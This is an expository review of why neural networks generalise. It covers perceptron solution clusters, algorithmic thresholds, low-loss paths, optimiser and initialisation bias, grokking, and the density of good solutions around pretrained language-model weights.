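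The calculation showed dense clusters at every $\alpha$ below 0.833, though the dense region shrank to nothing as $\alpha$ approached that value. Near the core of a cluster, there were almost as many solutions as there would be with no training examples. From about $\alpha = 0.77$, the calculation no longer described all distances correctly. Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the large structure around the cores breaks up at this point, which would make the cores hard to find and might explain why the practical algorithms stop working at about the same ratio. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same pattern for weights with more than two possible values.

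These calculations use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous. Abbe, Li and Sly later proved some of the results. They showed that at small $\alpha$ there is a rare cluster of solutions, linked by single flips, so wide that some of its members differ in almost every weight. According to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025), they also proved, under some technical assumptions, that clusters of width proportional to $N$ exist at every $\alpha$ where solutions exist.

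### Which solutions an efficient algorithm can reach

Mathematicians can guarantee much less than the practical algorithms achieve. Until 2026, the best proof for an efficient algorithm covered ratios up to 0.1. An online algorithm sets the weights one by one. It chooses each weight using the inputs that this weight multiplies in all the examples, and cannot change it after receiving the inputs for the next one. Jo and Lee (2026) proved in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* that their online algorithm almost always succeeds when $\alpha$ is below 0.327, and that no online algorithm can do so above 0.367.

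Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved that the chance of an online algorithm returning an isolated solution goes to zero as $N$ grows, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights. Any two solutions that complete this setting differ only in those few weights, so an isolated solution must be the only possible completion. The algorithm would have to choose every remaining weight correctly before the later inputs arrive. Li and Schoenbach show that an algorithm that could do this would do about as well by choosing each of the last weights as if it came next, and that such choices rarely lead to a setting with only one completion.

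*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the data change slightly. In large perceptrons, such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 84%. A stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution almost never finds an isolated one.

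Guess and check, by contrast, almost always returns an isolated solution, but it needs an exponential number of draws. So for the kinds of algorithm these theorems cover, efficient search returns almost entirely different solutions from guess and check.

Having other solutions nearby doesn't guarantee that a search can reach a solution. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, studied the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each sum must lie between two limits instead of on one side of zero. Barbier counted chains of solutions in which each differs only slightly from the next, and calculated when they become unstable. A search designed to follow these chains succeeded up to about the predicted point. That calculation assumed a simple shape for the chains, but Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, allowed more general shapes and again found that connected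 solutions exist only below a critical ratio of examples to weights. As the task became harder, the remaining connected solutions lay closer together and were more robust.

### Learning from a teacher

Random labels leave nothing to generalise. To study generalisation, researchers take the labels from a second binary perceptron, the teacher, with weights $W^T$. The teacher is always a solution, however many examples there are. For a solution $W$, the error rate on new examples is

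$$p = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{W\cdot W^T}{N}\right),$$

where $W\cdot W^T$ is the number of weights on which the two agree minus the number on which they differ. A solution that agrees with the teacher on 90% of the weights still has an error rate of 20.5%.

Baldassi and colleagues calculated that typical solutions are isolated in this case too, but that solutions in dense clusters generalise much better. The error rate they predicted for the clusters closely matched that of solutions found by one of the practical algorithms. As in Peleg and Hein's experiments on images, a search therefore finds solutions that generalise better than randomly drawn ones.

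However, the teacher, which is the best solution, is isolated. Baldassi and colleagues found that it looks like a typical solution except that it makes no errors on new data. Having many neighbours is therefore a sign of good generalisation among the solutions that algorithms find, but not a requirement for it. Fan and colleagues found something similar for flatness.

With enough examples, the teacher becomes the only solution. Each label gives at most one bit of information, so determining $N$ binary weights takes at least $N$ examples. Baldassi and colleagues give the actual threshold as $\alpha = 1.245$, while *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves a formula that gives about 1.249. Message passing sends estimates back and forth between the weights and the examples until they settle. The 2017 paper calculates that it finds the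 teacher only when $\alpha$ is at least about 1.493.

For 10,000 weights, this leaves a gap between about 12,490 and 14,930 examples where the data determine the teacher but no known efficient algorithm finds it. The algorithms that Baldassi and colleagues tested also fail around the threshold, from roughly $\alpha = 1$ to 1.5. The density of generalising solutions in the gap is 100%, because the only solution generalises perfectly. Guess and check would need about $2^{10{,}000}$ draws to find it. Researchers have not proved that every efficient algorithm must fail in the gap, but *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) reports that researchers believe the upper end of such gaps is a fundamental barrier.

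| Labels | Examples per weight | What happens there | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm works below this ratio | Proof |
| Random | 0.367 | No online algorithm works reliably above this ratio | Proof |
| Random | 0.69 to 0.75 | The practical algorithms stop finding solutions | Experiments |
| Random | 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Proof |
| Teacher | 1.249 | The data determine the teacher | Proof |
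| Teacher | 1.493 | Message passing starts to find the teacher | Calculation |

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

When weights vary continuously, a path of low training loss can connect two solutions. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths between image classifiers trained from different starting points. The paths were curved, because the loss was usually high on the straight line between two networks.

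Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, look for paths between two trained networks $w_A$ and $w_B$ of the form

$$w(t) = t\,w_A + (1-t)\,w_B + \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k \sin(k\pi t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The sine terms are zero at both ends, so they bend the path without moving its end points. An optimiser adjusts the vectors $b_k$ to lower the loss at 50 points along the path, and the highest remaining loss is the barrier. In small networks trained on MNIST digits, barriers between SGD solutions tended to be lower than those between solutions from a method that also uses curvature. The search gives only an upper limit on the barrier, because a path of another shape might have a lower one.

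One reason the loss can rise along the straight line between two solutions is that their hidden units are in different orders. Suppose a network with two ReLU units has learned the absolute value of $x$. Its first unit has an incoming weight of 1, its second has an incoming weight of −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the units gives another network that computes the same function. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If we first reorder the units of one network to match the other, the two networks are identical and the barrier disappears.

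With only two units, a curved path doesn't help either. The first unit's incoming weight would have to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and the other unit can't produce the absolute value alone. A third unit, which has an outgoing weight of zero at first, makes an exact path possible:

1. Set the third unit's incoming weight to 1, which has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero.
2. Lower the first unit's outgoing weight to zero while raising the third's to 1 at the same rate.
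3. Change the first unit's incoming weight to −1 while it is switched off.
4. Use the same method to move the second unit's job to the first, and then the third unit's job to the second.

The network computes the absolute value at every point along this path. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes a proof by Nguyen that covers much more general cases. Nguyen proved that in deep networks with enough extra units and piecewise linear activations, all the weight settings with a loss below any given limit form one connected set.

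Extra units can also remove local minima that aren't solutions. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network with unlimited data. When both networks had 17 hidden units, gradient descent often got stuck at one of several distinct levels of loss, because some units pointed the wrong way and the others compensated. With two more units in the network being trained, such minima became rare and most of the 10,000 simulated runs ended near zero loss.

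A solution set can also be star-shaped, meaning that it contains a central solution connected to every other solution by a straight line that stays inside the set. The straight line between two other solutions may cross a barrier, but a path through the centre always connects them within the set. A thick plus sign is star-shaped, although a straight line between the tips of two neighbouring arms leaves the shape. Yu and Morozov cite earlier evidence that solutions of overparameterised networks often form such sets.

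### Test accuracy along a path

Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. reported that test performance also stayed nearly constant along their paths. But low training loss alone doesn't guarantee this. In the two-weight model from the first section, moving along the line of solutions from (1, 1) to (5, −3) keeps the training loss at zero but steadily worsens the prediction for the new input.

Nguyen's theorem implies that the same can happen in deep networks. If a network meets the theorem's conditions and has both a good solution and a poisoned one, a path of low training loss joins them, and test accuracy must fall somewhere along it. The constant accuracy in the 2018 experiments therefore applies to paths between ordinarily trained networks and does not extend to all connected solutions.

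Baldassi and colleagues trained multilayer networks with binary weights on MNIST until the networks made no training errors, then took a random walk through neighbouring solutions. Test accuracy fell along the walk, although every solution on it fitted the training data perfectly.

### From the perceptron to deep networks

The perceptron's solutions are exactly isolated only because its weights are binary. If a network with continuous weights classifies every training example correctly and without ties, a small enough change to the weights leaves all the predicted labels the same, so every such solution has others right next to it. The closest equivalent to an isolated solution in these networks is one in a very narrow region.

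Continuous weights and spare hidden units make the paths in the examples above possible. Having many more weights than examples isn't enough by itself, because typical solutions of a large binary perceptron are isolated even at about 0.03 examples per weight, the ratio for the small Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

In *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021) adapt local entropy to continuous weights. They take the fraction of weight settings within a given distance of a solution that make no more training errors than it does, and divide the logarithm of that fraction by the number of weights. Researchers can estimate this value efficiently for some networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, as in the perceptron, rare wide regions exist alongside exponentially more numerous narrow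 ones, and solutions with higher local entropy tend to generalise better.

Nobody knows how to calculate local entropy efficiently for deep networks, so Pittorino and colleagues use training methods that approximately maximise it. One method trains several copies of a network while pulling them towards one another, which favours regions wide enough for all the copies to fit the data. Test accuracy improved on standard image classifiers. This supports a link between wide regions and generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, but it doesn't show what a random solution of a deep network looks like. The idea that most solutions of deep networks lie in narrow regions that training can't find therefore still rests on an analogy with the perceptron.

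## How the optimiser and the initialisation select a solution

The probability that guess and check returns a solution from a given set depends on the set's volume, while the probability that training does so depends on the volume of starting points from which the optimiser reaches the set. Suppose a network has a single weight, initialised uniformly at random between 0 and 10, and its solutions are all weights from 1 to 3 and from 7 to 7.1. Suppose also that gradient descent reaches the wide interval from every start below 4 and the narrow one from every other start. The wide interval contains 2/2.1, or about 95%, of the solution volume, but training ends there in only 40% of runs. If the starting weight were uniform between 0 and 5, that figure would rise to 80%, with the same solutions and the same optimiser.

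Scherlis and Belrose calculate the odds of ending in one region instead of another as the ratio of their volumes times the ratio by which training favours their points. In the example, the wide interval has 20 times the volume, but training favours points in the narrow one by a factor of 30, so the odds of ending in the wide interval are 2 to 3. In large networks, differences in volume may be far too large for such a factor to matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing this by estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given final behaviour.

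### How closely SGD follows volume

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared training with random sampling by counting how often each produces a given function. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 MNIST images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. The researchers trained a million networks from random starts, stopped each after the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

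Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the random solutions. When an infinitely wide network has random weights, its outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the network's function a Gaussian process. The covariances depend only on the images, the architecture and the weight prior. If we require the outputs for the training images to be close to 1 or −1, a formula gives the distribution of the outputs for the test images. They drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as the predicted label.

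The two methods agreed closely. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the results of each method. The probabilities of these functions under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The networks trained with SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the random solutions misclassified 1.61%. The methods also agreed well for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

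Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture's bias, already present in random networks, is the main reason networks generalise at all, while the choice of optimiser matters for smaller improvements. They argue that if one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, the volume of starting points that lead to it should usually be larger too. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes found in nature tend to be those that random sequences produce most often.

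The argument requires large differences in volume, and the agreement between training and random sampling broke down when these were smaller. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images, while random solutions misclassified 5.8%. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random sample but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Training found nearly all the functions that were common in the random sample, but it also found many rare ones that generalised worse.

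There are two reasons to be cautious about the close agreement on clean labels. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, so the experiment doesn't test narrow ones. Requiring outputs close to 1 or −1 is also stricter than guess and check, because it excludes networks that only just fit the data, which may generalise worse. The stricter requirement could help explain why Peleg and Hein found a large gap between random and trained networks and Mingard and colleagues didn't. Mingard and colleagues also used a much larger training set, which probably matters too.

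For the cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues required only that the outputs have the correct signs. This meant they had to approximate the probabilities further, and they mostly calculated them for functions that the optimiser had already found. These calculations can't show how often random sampling returns functions that training never finds. But a separate estimate, using randomly chosen functions at each error rate, gave far higher probabilities to functions with few errors.

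Identifying each function by only 100 labels also makes it easier for SGD and random sampling to agree. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's frequency can be predicted by multiplying the error rates for the individual images. Two methods that misclassify the same images at similar rates will therefore produce similar frequencies for whole functions. The agreement still shows that SGD and random sampling make similar mistakes, but it is closer to a match between 100 error rates than to a separate match for each of a thousand functions.

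### Uneven sampling within a low-loss region

Even if training chose regions in proportion to their volume, it would not sample the points within each region evenly. Scherlis and Belrose show this with the quadratic loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. With very small steps, gradient descent shrinks each coordinate at its own rate:

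$$\theta_i(t) = e^{-h_i t}\,\theta_i(0).$$

Suppose two directions have curvatures 4 and 1, and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in both. At time 3, the standard deviation is $e^{-12}$ in the steep direction and $e^{-3}$ in the shallow one, which is about 8,100 times as large. In a fair sample of the region below a given loss, the standard deviation in the shallow direction would be only twice that in the steep one. In the two-weight model, gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights because the curvature in that direction is zero.

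Random noise of the right strength would correct the imbalance if it were constant and equal in all directions. With such noise, SGD would behave like a posterior sampler, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). In practice, the noise from SGD's random batches is stronger along steep directions. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size first moves towards an optimum and then wanders around it. With suitable settings, the points it visits approximate the posterior near that optimum, but this result doesn't predict which region SGD will reach.

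### Proved preferences for large margins and low rank

For some simple models, theorems describe which solution gradient descent selects. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues for logistic regression, which is a single linear layer with a cross-entropy loss. If a straight boundary can separate the classes and there is no regularisation, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

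An example's gradient shrinks as its output difference $g$ grows. The gradient at $g = 10$ is about 22,000 times as large as at $g = 20$. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary therefore cause almost all of the change in the weights, and this change increases those examples' distance from the boundary relative to the size of the weights.

For example, let the input (1, 0) belong to one class and (−1, 0) to the other. Any weight vector with a positive first component separates them. With a Gaussian prior, guess and check returns all these directions equally often, while gradient descent converges to the single direction (1, 0), which has zero volume.

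Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If training starts at (0, 5), the second weight stays at 5 and the first grows roughly as the logarithm of time. With very small steps, the first weight reaches 10 after about 22,000 units of time, and the direction is then still 27 degrees from its limit. The first weight reaches 50 after about $5 \times 10^{21}$ units, with the direction still 6 degrees away. In a run of ordinary length, the starting point can therefore matter more than the limit that the theorem describes.

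The preference for low rank depends on starting with small weights. Suppose a model represents the matrix with $a$ and $b$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where $a = p^2$ and $b = q^2$. This is the product of two identical weight matrices. If the only measurement is $2a + b = 2$, there are infinitely many solutions, including $a = 1$, $b = 0$, which has rank one. Gradient descent on half the squared error, again with very small steps, changes the weights at the rates

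$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4rp, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 2rq, \qquad r = 2 - 2a - b.$$

$\log p$ changes twice as fast as $\log q$. If both weights start at $s$, then $p/s = (q/s)^2$ throughout training, so $b = sp$ at the end. Starting both at 0.01 gives $a = 0.995$ and $b = 0.01$, which is close to rank one, while starting both at 1 gives $a = 0.61$ and $b = 0.78$. As the starting weights approach zero, the result converges to the rank-one matrix.

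Alexander and colleagues rely on a similar theorem about gradient descent, which covers larger matrices with a low-rank target and also assumes small starting weights. The preference is useful only because the target has low rank. If the correct answer in the example were $a = 0.61$ and $b = 0.78$, gradient descent from small starting weights would not find it.

In image classifiers, the scale also matters because very large starting weights can stall training, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

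### Starting from random labels

A network can also fail to generalise if its training starts from weights that have memorised meaningless labels. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas made several copies of every training image, set a random subset of pixels in each copy to zero and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies, then continued training it on the original images with their true labels. Constructing this initialisation requires only unlabelled images, unlike the search for poisoned solutions.

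They compared this with training from an ordinary random start and tested three common additions to SGD. Data augmentation randomly shifts or mirrors the training images. L2 regularisation adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which favours small weights. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

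| Addition to plain SGD | Test accuracy, ordinary start | Test accuracy, random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and L2 | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the random-label start lowered test accuracy by almost 29 points. The drop was as large as 40 points in other combinations of network and dataset. Any one of the three additions removed most of the drop, and all three together removed it completely.

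Augmentation and L2 regularisation change the loss, so they also change which solutions have low loss. Momentum changes neither the loss nor the volume of any set of solutions, but it still improved accuracy from the bad start by 33 points. This may be because momentum makes the steps larger in directions where successive gradients agree, which could carry the network further from its start.

Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start, which came from training on random labels. While fitting the true labels from there, the weights moved by only 21% of their final size, compared with 95% from a random start. But the bad solution was about as near to the random start as the good one was, at a distance of 88% of its own size, so good solutions aren't simply closer to ordinary starts.

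These results rule out the claim that nearly any procedure that fits the data will generalise. They are compatible with the narrower claim that SGD usually generalises from ordinary initialisations, because random initialisation is extremely unlikely to produce a network that has memorised random labels.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Ordinary runs can also end at solutions that behave differently, even if the usual test set doesn't reveal it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of an added final layer and in the order of the training examples. On new examples from the same source, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%,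 and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. A model that does this will conclude from "the judge thanked the actor" that the actor thanked the judge. On pairs whose subject and object are swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies; guessing would give 50%.

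*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that relied on shared words and those that made some use of sentence structure lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Training therefore reached both kinds from nearly the same starting point, and small random differences determined which kind each copy became. If training found each kind in proportion to its volume near the pretrained weights, and one kind had overwhelmingly more volume there, almost all copies should have been of that kind.

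The results also show that the density of generalising solutions depends on which new data we test on. All 100 copies generalise to sentences from the original source, but many fail on HANS. McCoy and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few generalised well.

Some of the variation between seeds is only luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much would remain with unlimited test data from the same source, using 1,000 runs each of a small and a large version of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the small model and 2.24 for the large one. With unlimited test data, these figures would be about 0.21 and 2.08. The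 small model's runs were therefore nearly equally good, while the large model's differed in quality.

### Grokking

In grokking, a training run first reaches a solution that fits the training data but generalises poorly, and only much later reaches one that generalises well. Both solutions come from the same architecture, data and initial weights, so differences in these can't explain why the poor one comes first.

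Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can produce this delay. In the two-weight model, let training start at (4, −4) and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

with $\lambda = 0.001$. The sum of the weights approaches 2 quickly and is within about 1% of it after 2.3 units of time. At that point the weights are near (5, −3), the solution that generalises badly. The difference between the weights shrinks only as $8e^{-\lambda t}$. It falls below 1, the limit for generalising, after about 2,080 units, 900 times as long as it took to fit the data. Without weight decay, this run would never generalise.

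*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) proves a general version of this result for small weight decay $\lambda$. If the loss meets mild conditions and training would converge without weight decay, training has two phases. The weights first follow nearly the same path as without weight decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift slowly along this set in the direction that reduces their size. Generalisation improves during the drift if smaller weights generalise better, as in the example, even if generalising solutions are rare.

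Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose that generalising solutions are common but the optimiser is slow to reach them. They trained a small one-layer transformer on half of all pairs of numbers below 67 to calculate one of three expressions modulo 67: $x + y$, $x^2 + y$, or $x^3 + xy^2 + y$. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the network grokked the two simpler expressions but never learned the third.

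Zhang and colleagues used the molecular-dynamics version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. For both learnable expressions, a typical network with low training loss generalised well, and far better than the networks AdamW reached at the same loss before grokking. For the third expression, typical low-loss networks also failed to generalise. Larger volume was therefore associated with better generalisation only when the task suited the architecture.

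Zhang and colleagues compare early training to the rapid cooling of a liquid, which may trap it as a disordered glass that then changes very slowly. Slower cooling can let the liquid form an ordered crystal. They argue that AdamW similarly lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a state where it has memorised the data. Because gradients are tiny at low loss, the network then takes a long time to reach the generalising solutions, which occupy a larger volume.

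Rubin and colleagues had earlier theorised that grokking is a phase transition like freezing, in which the network must cross a barrier between two stable states. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier. At low training loss, the total volume of networks with a given accuracy didn't dip between the memorising and the generalising networks. But because this volume is a total, a particular memorising network could still be cut off from the generalising ones, even if other networks with intermediate accuracy are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues also note that Rubin and colleagues studied different networks and data.

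In another theory, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute grokking to the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that grokking largely disappears if training keeps the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) fixed at 30. With the norm fixed, networks trained with AdamW stayed close to the typical networks throughout training, though their test accuracy was slightly lower.

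Smaller weights aren't necessary for generalisation, though. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser called WanD, which estimates the volume at each level of training loss during training, pushes the network away from levels it has already visited, and adds random noise. On modular addition it generalised after about 2,000 steps, similar to AdamW, but with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalising, even though the norm of the weights rose to about 175. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near the point of generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues have tested it only on arithmetic.

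Fan and colleagues measured a shrinking local volume during grokking, but this doesn't contradict the glass explanation, which concerns total volume. The two-weight example and the transformer experiment suggest that we can infer little about density from grokking alone. Generalisation can be delayed because generalising solutions are rare and weight decay leads to them slowly, or because they are common but the optimiser explores slowly.

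### Batch size, step size and optimisers

Mingard and colleagues also compared optimisers on telling odd digits from even ones, using the same network and training set as before.

| Method | Loss | Average error on 100 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, infinite width | Squared error | 1.61% |
| SGD, batches of 32 | Squared error | 1.88% |
| Adagrad, trained for 64 epochs after fitting | Squared error | 1.53% |
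| Adam, batches of 32 | Cross-entropy | 1.13% |
| Adam, batches of 128 | Cross-entropy | 2.20% |
| Adam, batches of 512 | Cross-entropy | 2.67% |
| Adam, batches of 512, steps four times as large | Cross-entropy | 2.14% |

With the cross-entropy loss, larger batches more than doubled the test error, and larger steps reversed part of this increase. With the squared error, larger batches improved generalisation, so small batches do not always find better solutions. The differences are also small in absolute terms, because each misclassified image adds one percentage point to the error rate on this test set.

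Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* that ResNet-18 can generalise well on CIFAR-10 without the random noise of small batches, which is usually thought to help SGD avoid bad solutions. They trained it with all 50,000 training images in every batch, and it reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a well-tuned SGD run. This training still used random data augmentation, but accuracy stayed above 95% after they removed that source of randomness too.

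Full-batch training didn't achieve this with the usual settings, which gave sharp solutions that fitted and generalised poorly. Geiping and colleagues trained for more steps, limited the size of the gradients and added explicit regularisation. They based the regularisation on earlier work showing that SGD with step size $\tau$ approximately minimises a modified loss,

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\tau}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla L_j(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

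where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$ and $m$ is the number of batches. The extra term penalises solutions at which individual batches still have large gradients. Suppose two batches have gradients of 1 and −1 at some point. Their average is zero, so full-batch gradient descent stops there. The extra term equals $\tau/4$ at that point, which gives SGD a reason to move to a place where the batches agree.

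The experiment shows that networks can generalise without random batches, but not that the volume of solutions is enough by itself for generalisation, because the regularisation was chosen to replace a bias that SGD would otherwise introduce.

Even without random batches, the step size limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction around a quadratic minimum, each step of size $\tau$ multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1 - \tau h$. When $\tau h$ is greater than 2, the distance grows and gradient descent can't settle there. A step size of 0.1 therefore rules out quadratic minima with a curvature above 20 in any direction, and a step size of 0.05 rules out those with a curvature above 40. Geiping and colleagues describe earlier findings that full-batch gradient descent moves towards sharper regions until it gets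 close to this limit, when the loss suddenly rises and then recovers.

According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Wang and Roberts (2026) found that such instabilities guide training towards flatter regions. The steepest directions rotate while training is unstable, which helps the network leave sharp regions. However, the experiments on local volume showed that flatter solutions don't always generalise better.

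Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam may generalise worse than SGD because they partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. These optimisers take relatively larger steps in directions with small gradients, which makes their movement more like a search over functions than over weights. Simple functions then benefit less from having many weight settings. The suggestion rests on argument rather than measurement, and the results of Mingard and colleagues give it little support. Adagrad, another adaptive optimiser, had a lower error than SGD with the squared-error loss, although it trained for longer.

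Yu and Morozov compared SGD with L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss to set the direction of each step. They trained four small networks on MNIST from 75 random starts with each method and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached considerably lower training loss, and its solutions had larger weights and were further apart. In three of the four networks, test loss under L-BFGS rose sharply as training continued. The exception was an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce images instead of classifying them.

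The classifiers' test loss can rise without the classifiers making more mistakes, because cross-entropy also rises when a network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using curvature, since L-BFGS used the whole training set at every step and SGD used batches of 64. When Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods performed about equally well on the test data.

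## The density of good solutions around pretrained weights

Pretraining adjusts a large language model's weights to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular tasks, such as solving mathematical problems, starting from these weights rather than random ones. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) asked how often a small random change to the pretrained weights improves the model on such a task.

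They start from pretrained weights $\theta$, add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = P_{\epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the score on the task and $m$ is the required improvement. If 30 of 500 random changes raise accuracy by at least five percentage points, the estimate of $\delta(0.05)$ is 6%.

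This quantity differs from the density of generalising solutions. It is a share of all the networks drawn, whether or not they fit any training set, and those networks are drawn from close to one trained network instead of from the whole weight prior. In so many dimensions, nearly every draw lies at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the trained network, where $d$ is the number of weights, so the draws form a thin shell around it.

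We therefore can't infer the density of good solutions under random initial weights from a high density in this cloud, because random initial weights would almost never fall inside it. Gradient descent needed an enormous amount of data to reach the centre of the cloud. When Gan and Isola applied random guessing to networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size.

### How often a random change helps

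Gan and Isola measured the density of good solutions around Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights by testing 500 random changes to each model's weights. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the share of changes that matched or exceeded the original model's accuracy rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. It rose from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target. The share that beat the original model's accuracy by larger margins, including five percentage points, also rose with model size.

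The 64% and 60% figures use a margin of zero. If noise only changed which questions a model answers correctly, without changing its underlying accuracy, about half of the changed models would match or beat the original by luck. These figures therefore mainly show that the noise does little harm to the largest model. Gan and Isola used the same $\sigma$ of 0.005 for all model sizes, so part of the trend may be due to noise damaging small models more easily.

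The density may also depend on the model family, so a measurement on Qwen2.5 alone may not apply to others. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 15.8 points. Other popular open models didn't benefit in this way.

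Gan and Isola also tested whether the improved models were better at everything or only at particular tasks. They ranked 500 changed models on each of seven tasks, calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtracted the average correlation from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated on average. This value increased with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the changed models are specialists, which improve on some tasks and get worse on others. However, the rankings would also be unrelated if all the models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. The measure therefore can't distinguish specialists from noise unless the differences between models also appear on new questions.

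### Three regimes in a small model

Gan and Isola trained a small network on one-dimensional signals to find out what makes good solutions dense. The network takes a stretch of a curve and predicts the next value, then uses its own predictions to continue the curve. They randomly changed the network's weights in 1,000 different ways and tested how well each changed network continued a straight line.

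| Pretraining | Effect of random changes | Name of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost no effect on the predictions, and no good continuations | Needle in a haystack |
| Mixed signals, such as lines, sine waves and square waves | Many different continuations, some close to the correct line | Thicket |
| Straight lines only | Almost no room for improvement, because the original network is already nearly perfect | Plateau |

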